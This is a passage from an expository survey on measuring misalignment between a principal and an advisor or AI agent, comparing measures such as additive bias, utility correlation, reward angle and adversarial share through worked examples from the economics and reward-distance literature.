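The guarantee assumes that an untruthful advisor does as much damage as possible. If the principal instead knows what such an advisor wants, she can predict his behavior, and the payoff can then fall suddenly as credibility declines.

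In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) consider a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. Investing 2 units earns the firm 1 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, while investing 1 unit earns it ¾ or −¼. The firm therefore invests 2 units if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least ¾, 1 unit if it thinks the probability is between ¼ and ¾, and nothing if lower.

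The leader publicly chooses what kind of report the central bank will produce. With probability χ the bank carries out this plan, and otherwise the leader secretly picks the message. The firm can't tell which happened. An untruthful message is an attempt to raise investment, not to harm the firm.

With full credibility, the leader's best report is deliberately vague. Good news leaves the firm 75% sure that the economy is good, and bad news leaves it 25% sure, so it invests 2 units half the time and 1 unit otherwise, for an average of 1.5.

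As credibility falls, the firm discounts good news because the leader always sends good news when she interferes. She can compensate by commissioning a more informative report. At χ = ⅔, the report has to reveal the state completely. The firm then hears good news in every good economy and in a third of bad ones, so good news leaves it 75% sure that the economy is good, just enough for it to invest 2 units. Its average investment is 4/3. If χ is any lower, the firm won't invest 2 units even after good news from a fully informative report. The leader then does best to reveal nothing, and the firm invests 1 unit. Her payoff therefore drops from 4/3 to 1 just below χ = ⅔.

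The firm is the principal here, and its payoff jumps at the same point. The table compares the firm's profit in the leader's favourite equilibrium with its profit if the official report always revealed the state, and with the guarantee from Dworczak and Smolin's formula. The guarantee sets α equal to χ and assumes that a truthful advisor reveals the state.

| Credibility χ | Average investment, leader chooses the report | Firm's profit, leader chooses the report | Firm's profit, fully informative report | Firm's guarantee |
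|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.667 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the leader chooses the report, the firm's profit is 1 − χ as her credibility χ falls from 0.75 to ⅔, so the firm gains from the fall. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust, because the leader has to reveal more when the firm is suspicious. A guarantee can't show this pattern, since it never falls when α rises.

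Comparing the two middle profit columns shows that the firm's profit drops suddenly when the leader chooses the report because she stops commissioning a useful one. If the official report stays fully informative, the firm earns χ/2 when χ is above ⅔ and ¼ + χ/8 when it is below. These lines meet at ⅔, so its profit has a kink there but doesn't jump. Whenever the untruthful advisor's behaviour stays the same, the principal's best payoff is again the highest of several straight lines and can't jump.

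Such drops are common in this kind of model, where the sender cares only about the receiver's action. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that the sender's best equilibrium payoff falls suddenly for some prior beliefs and some level of credibility, unless she could get her best possible response by revealing every state. But they also prove that a sudden fall at χ = 1 is a knife-edge case, which requires the receiver to choose the sender's favourite action only when he is certain that some state has not occurred. In the investment example, the firm makes the large investment even when it sees a 25% chance of a bad economy, so the leader loses nothing until χ falls below ¾.

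## Converting between measures, and choosing one

Some of these measures are the same quantity on different scales, so a principal can convert one into another. Others cannot be converted, because two advisors can have the same value on one measure yet give the principal different payoffs.

### One payoff on several scales

When an advisor picks the best of ten options and the utilities are jointly normal, the principal gets 1.54ρ on average, which is a fraction ρ of what an aligned advisor would get her. That fraction equals cos θ in terms of the angle, and 1 − 2*d*² in terms of the Pearson distance *d* = √((1 − ρ)/2).

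The adversarial share *q* is defined for a different problem, one with two actions in each state. With equal stakes, 1 − 2*q* is both the fraction of the aligned payoff that the principal keeps and the correlation between the two utilities, so *q* equals *d*².

| Fraction of aligned payoff kept | Correlation ρ | Angle θ | Pearson distance *d* | Adversarial share *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 8° | 0.07 | 0.5% |
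| 90% | 0.9 | 26° | 0.22 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 60° | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0% | 0 | 90° | 0.71 | 50% |
| −100% | −1 | 180° | 1 | 100% |

The same small misalignment can look more or less dangerous depending on the scale. The first degree away from perfect alignment reduces the payoff by 0.015% of its maximum, and a degree near 90° reduces it by 1.7%. On the correlation scale, each drop of 0.01 reduces it by exactly 1%, so the first small departures matter as much as later ones.

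However, a continuous one-to-one relabelling can't create or remove a jump or change its height, though it can move the jump along the axis. If the payoff approaches 5 from one side of a point and 1 from the other, it still approaches 5 and 1 on the two sides of the corresponding point on the new scale, because nearby advisors stay nearby.

Kinks are less robust, because a change of measure can remove them. A principal who can ignore the advisor gets 1.54ρ when ρ is positive and 0 otherwise, so her payoff has a kink at ρ = 0. Suppose we replace ρ with *y*, which equals √ρ when ρ is zero or positive and −√|ρ| when ρ is negative. Her payoff is then 1.54*y*² when *y* is positive and 0 otherwise, which has no kink because the new scale stretches the region around zero without limit.

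The conversion from the mixing weight *t* to correlation can be discontinuous. If the other objective is −*u*, the mixed objective has a correlation of 1 with the principal's utility for every *t* below ½ and −1 for every *t* above ½. The curve's jump at *t* = ½ therefore becomes a difference between two isolated points on the correlation scale.

If the other objective is instead uncorrelated with *u* and equally variable, the conversion is continuous:

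$$\rho = \frac{1-t}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2+t^2}}.$$

A 10% loss in the best-of-ten problem then corresponds to a weight of about 33%. If the other objective varies ten times as much, the same loss corresponds to a weight of about 4.6%.

### Advisors whom one number can't separate

These conversions work because the advisors differ in only one way. When they can differ in two, any single number leaves out some of the divergence, and what it leaves out depends on the measure.

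Two advisors with the same additive bias can leave the principal with different losses. Suppose an investor can invest either everything or nothing. Her ideal share ω is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and her loss is the distance between ω and the share invested. Both advisors also consider ω ideal, so their bias is zero. The first shares her loss function and invests when ω is above ½. The second minds overshooting half as much as undershooting, so he invests when ω is above ⅓. Under full delegation, the investor loses 0.25 on average with the first advisor and 0.278 with the second.

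Two advisors at the same angle from the principal can still make choices that are worth different amounts to her. Suppose the principal again values outcomes A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0. One advisor values them at 8, 1 and 0, and another at 7, 8 and 0. With equal weights on the outcomes, both advisors are exactly 30° from her, a correlation of 0.87. If each advisor chooses one of the three outcomes, the first picks A, worth 10 to her, and the second picks B, worth 6.

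The two advisors in the 100-state example have the same adversarial share, since each opposes the principal in one state, but she averages 10.97 with one and −9.01 with the other.

In Dworczak and Smolin's two-action problem, the investor likewise did better at the same α when untruthful advisors recommended every project than when they recommended only the bad one.

### The six measures compared

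The payoffs below come from the examples used for each measure, so their sizes can't be compared across rows. Correlation has two rows because utilities and ideal actions behave differently. "Rescaling" means multiplying either party's utility by a positive number.

| Measure | Unchanged by rescaling? | Extremes reached | Payoff under full delegation | Payoff when the principal responds optimally | Information needed |
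|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight *t* | No | Aligned; adversarial only if the other objective is −*u* | With −*u*, a jump at ½; with an unrelated trait, flat and then a kink at ½ | With −*u*, a drop from 4/9 to 0 at ½; with the trait, 4/9 and then (4/9)(1 − *t*)/*t* | The other objective and its units |
| Additive bias *b* | Yes, but it depends on the action's units | Aligned only | −*b*² | With talk, about −*b*/3 with kinks, flat from ¼; with a cap, −*b*² + 4*b*³/3 up to ½ | Both parties' ideal actions |
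| Correlation of utilities | Yes | Both | 1.54ρ with ten options | 1.54ρ above 0, then flat | Both utilities and how often each option arises |
| Correlation of ideal actions | Yes | Neither for certain | −2(1 − ρ) | With talk, −1 + ρ²/(2 − ρ) above 0, then flat (Laplace case) | How the two ideals vary together |
| Angle θ | Yes, but it depends on the attributes' units | Both | cos θ on a disc, steps on a square | On a disc, cos θ up to 90°, then 0 | Both reward vectors and the set of possible choices |
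| Adversarial share *q* | Yes | Both | 1 − 2*q* | 1 − 2*q* up to ½, then 0; 1 − *q* if she can recognise the states | Which states are adversarial, how common they are and what is at stake |
| Probability *p* of an adversary | Yes | Both | 1 − 2*p* | 1 − 2*p* up to ½, then 0; no kink in the doctor's problem | Evidence about which kind of advisor she has |

In practice, the last column often determines which measure to use. A company that buys an AI system may have no access to its reward function and so can't compute the angle, but it can still compare the system's recommended actions with the ones it wanted.

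### How the range of decisions matters

A payoff curve also depends on which decisions the principal hands over. An advisor's utilities can be rescaled so that A is worth 10 to him, B is worth *m* and C is worth 0. If he must pick A, B or C, the principal gets 10 when *m* is between 0 and 10, and 6 when *m* is higher.

Now give him a different set of decisions. He chooses between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise, where *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The principal prefers the gamble when *p* is above 0.6, and the advisor prefers it when *p* is above *m*/10. Averaging her loss over the values of *p* on which they disagree gives

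$$\frac{(m-6)^2}{20} \quad \text{for } 0 \le m \le 10,$$

and 0.8 for any larger *m*. The advisor changes in the same way as before, but the curve has no jump. Each gamble has its own switching point, and averaging spreads the switches out.

The ranking of advisors can change too. The advisor with values of 8, 1 and 0 was harmless in the three-way choice, but with these gambles the principal loses 1.13 on average by relying on him. With the advisor whose values are 7, 8 and 0, she lost 4 before and now loses 0.80.

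### Delegating everything

A principal who hands over every possible decision needs far more agreement. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when she would do at least as well by delegating as by choosing for herself, whatever the decision. It starts with an agent that shares her utility. Dorst and colleagues had already proved that she must then trust the agent's expectations completely, meaning that if she learns the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must also expect it to be at least *t*.

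If the utilities may differ, Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal can delegate everything to the agent if and only if the agent shares every strict preference between acts that she would have after learning the agent's beliefs and utilities. An act here is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and that both parties maximise expected utility. It also needs four conditions:

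- The agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities.
- If the agent is indifferent between two acts and picks one, there is some chance that an agent with the same beliefs and utilities would pick the other. Ties therefore can't always go the principal's way.
- Any two acts can be spliced together, so that the first applies if some event happens and the second applies if it doesn't.
- There are two outcomes, one of which the principal strictly prefers, and for each there is an act that yields it in every state.

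The proof uses one disagreement to construct a decision that the principal loses by delegating. Suppose an agent with a certain profile of beliefs and utilities would choose act *b* where the principal would want *a*. Splicing gives two new acts. One leads to *a* if the agent has that profile, the other leads to *b*, and both lead to the same third act otherwise. An agent with that profile knows its own profile, so it picks the version with *b*. The principal does worse in that case than if she had picked the version with *a*, and no better in any other, so she should make this decision herself.

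Conversely, if the principal and agent always agree on strict preferences, the agent's choice is the one the principal ranks best for every profile the agent might have, so delegation can't do worse on average.

The result is very demanding partly because it allows odd decisions. The decision that causes the loss is a bet whose terms depend on what is in the agent's own mind, and few principals will ever face such a bet. Under the theorem, any loss is also a failure, however small. An advisor at 0.1° would fail just as both advisors at 30° do, even though the angle bound limits its harm in any single decision to 0.17% of the option set's diameter (for a reward vector of length 1).

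### Delegating a known class

A principal who knows roughly what she will delegate can accept much more disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet that costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain has a 50% chance. The agent will estimate either 60% or 40%, and she thinks both estimates are much too close to 50%. In her view, rain is certain if the agent estimates 60% and impossible if it estimates 40%.

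Delegating never hurts the principal, whatever the price. The agent always bets below 0.4 and never bets above 0.6, just as she would herself. Between those prices, it bets only when rain is coming. At a price of 0.5, delegating is worth 0.25 to her, compared with 0 if she decides alone. The two still disagree, because at a price of 0.9 she would want to bet on hearing the estimate of 60%, and the agent would refuse.

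Their box examples bring in different values. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it closed and get 0. Opening is worth 2 on average, so on her own she always opens. Bob looks into another box first, which rules out one of the two values that hers doesn't hold. He also gets some extra utility *c* from opening. (It has to apply to opening alone, since a constant added to every outcome would change nothing.) If Alice lets Bob decide, her payoff as a function of *c* is a staircase:

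| Bob's extra utility *c* from opening | When he opens the box | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below −5.5 | Never | 0 |
| −5.5 to −1.5 | Only if he has ruled out −5 | 1.83 |
| −1.5 to 1 | If he has ruled out −5 or 3 | 2.33 |
| Above 1 | Always | 2 |

A Bob with *c* = 0.9 is misaligned but as useful to Alice as a perfectly aligned one, and she should delegate to him. In the original example, *c* is equally likely to be 4 or −3, so delegating gets her 23/12 (about 1.92) on average, and she should keep the decision. Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion but overstate the margin, because their total for Bob leaves out two of the cases in which he opens a good box.

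In a second example the box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. The average is −12.50, so Alice leaves it closed. Bob again rules out one value, but he values a gain or loss by the square root of its size, so that −400 counts as −20 and 225 as 15. The true value and the value he rules out give twelve equally likely cases:

| Value Bob rules out | His average utility from opening | His choice | Alice's total over the three cases |
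|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 10 | Open | 350 |
| 25 | 5/3 | Open | −75 |
| 100 | 0 | Leave closed | 0 |
| 225 | −5/3 | Leave closed | 0 |

Alice gains $275 over the twelve cases, or $22.92 per box, so she does better by delegating than by deciding alone. An aligned Bob with the same information would earn her $29.17 per box, because he would leave the box closed after ruling out 25. The misalignment therefore costs her 21% of the value of aligned advice. The angle between their utilities is only about 7° if a closed box counts as a fifth outcome and all five are weighted equally.

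The payoffs don't support Herrmann and colleagues' further claim that Alice should delegate even if Bob charges $50. If she pays for every box, she loses $27.08 on average, and if she pays only when he opens one, she still loses $2.08. The score in their main text, −700/12, leaves out the fee, and the conference version, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, repeats it. Bob's information protects Alice from the −400, although they credit his aversion to risk. The square root shrinks large losses as well as large gains, which is why he opens the box in the one situation where an aligned adviser would not.

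Misalignment can also matter less than which options the agent can reach. In a third example, Alice and Bob share beliefs and values, but Bob has access to two extra boxes, one worth 2.5 on average and the other 5. Alice averages 0.67 over her three boxes, and Bob averages 1.90 over his five. Even a hostile Bob would be worth hiring if he had to open one of the extra boxes, since Alice's best box is worth only 2. None of the measures in the comparison table accounts for the agent's reach or the accuracy of the advisor's beliefs.

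### Should a measure track the worst case?

Skalse and colleagues argue for choosing a measure that bounds worst-case regret from above and below, as the STARC metrics do. They call a measure with the upper bound sound and one with the lower bound complete. Relying on an unsound measure can lead people to accept a dangerous advisor, while relying on an incomplete measure can lead them to reject a harmless advisor. Since measures with both properties differ only by constant factors, Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially settled how to measure the distance between reward functions.

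Most of the six measures fail this test as they stand:

- A mixing weight of 0.49 on −*u* does no harm at all, so that measure isn't complete.
- The investor's second advisor had zero bias but cost her something, so additive bias isn't sound.
- The plain adversarial share isn't complete, because a state in which almost nothing is at stake counts as much as any other.
- A correlation can fail both ways if the reference distribution includes moves that never happen, as EPIC does.

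The angle passes if it is unaffected by differences that can't change how policies compare. Skalse and colleagues note that every STARC metric agrees with this angle up to constant factors.

Weighting the adversarial share by stakes also fixes it. Let *w* be the weighted share. Under full delegation, the principal loses a fraction *w* of the range between her best and worst payoffs. She loses more under some restricted menus, because the advisor will accept any change that gains him at least as much in the adversarial states as he loses elsewhere. He can therefore take *w* from her in the adversarial states. If *w* is at most ½, they can both lose another *w* in the states where their interests coincide. Her worst-case regret is 2*w* of the range, capped at 100%, so it is small exactly when *w* is small.

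A principal facing a known class of decisions can reply that worst-case regret is the wrong target. The two advisors at 30° have the same worst-case regret over all choices between lotteries on A, B and C, 47.5% of her range, so a measure that tracked it perfectly would rate them the same. The first reaches it by taking a one-in-eight chance of A over B for certain, and the second by taking a seven-in-eight chance of B over A for certain. But if the only decision is which of A, B and C to take, her regret is 0 with the first advisor and 4 with the second.

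Skalse and colleagues partly concede the point, describing their definition of regret as fairly strong and suggesting that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures. When the class of decisions is known, the natural weaker target is average regret over the decisions the principal expects. The expression (*m* − 6)²/20 gave this average for the gambles.

The reply is only as reliable as her knowledge of the class of decisions the advisor will face. If she expects a choice among A, B and C but the advisor faces a choice between B and a gamble, the advisor that seemed harmless becomes the more harmful one. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an AI agent may also bring about decisions its user would never otherwise have faced. Worst-case regret suits a principal who can't say what the advisor will be deciding in a year. It is too strict for a principal who wants help with a fixed, repetitive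 task, because she would reject advisors who would have served her well.

### Advice for three kinds of principal

A principal who delegates outright should start with the payoff. If she can list the decisions and predict the advisor's choices, she can calculate what she will get and doesn't need a divergence measure. Otherwise, the next best option is to use a sample of past decisions, drawn in proportion to their stakes. For low-stakes decisions that recur, Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning by trial, sometimes delegating and sometimes not. In their simulations, a standard learning rule settled on the better option when the payoffs didn't vary too much.

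When the principal needs a summary number, it should match the kind of choice the advisor is making. If he is choosing a quantity and her loss is quadratic, her expected loss is the average squared gap between their ideal actions. If he is picking from a list, the correlation between their utilities works when those utilities are close to jointly normal, but she should separately check the options at the top of his ranking, since those are the ones he will pick.

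A principal who can adjust the advice she receives needs to separate the predictable part of the gap from the rest. Suppose one advisor always recommends investing €500 too much, and another is off by €500 in either direction at random. If she delegates the decision fully, the two are equally bad for her. If she can adjust their recommendations, she can subtract €500 from the first advisor's and lose nothing, but she can't correct the second's. She should therefore measure the average bias and the remaining variance separately. When she compares the advisor's ideal actions with her own, she needs to know how strongly the advisor reacts to circumstances as well as the correlation. She can then halve the recommendations of an advisor who reports honestly but always reacts twice as strongly as she would.

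That calculation assumes the advisor doesn't anticipate the discount. If he does, the payoff follows the cheap-talk curves. The exception is when he chooses what to learn and expecting a discount leads him to study the principal's interests too, as in the cases Deimen and Szalay identify.

A principal who needs a guarantee should use the probability that the advisor is truthful, if she has a defensible estimate of it. She then needs to know what truthful reports would look like, but nothing about an untruthful advisor's goals. Dworczak and Smolin also give her a way to confirm that no other rule has a better guarantee than the one proposed. It is enough to find a pattern of misreporting that does the most harm under the proposed rule, and for which that rule is also the best response to every message. In their model, she would never gain by showing the advisor her own private information.

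The principal may not have to treat all her decisions alike. In an example from Fudenberg and Liang, a hospital has three groups of patients, and treatment would help 4/9 of the youngest, 7/10 of the middle group and 1/10 of the oldest. The hospital chooses both a quota and how informative the AI's data may be. As it puts more weight on the worst case, it stops relying on the AI first for the oldest group (at a weight of about 0.56), then for the middle group (0.71) and finally for the youngest (0.90). It relies on the AI longest for the group whose success rate is closest to one half, where its own information is least useful for deciding whom to treat.
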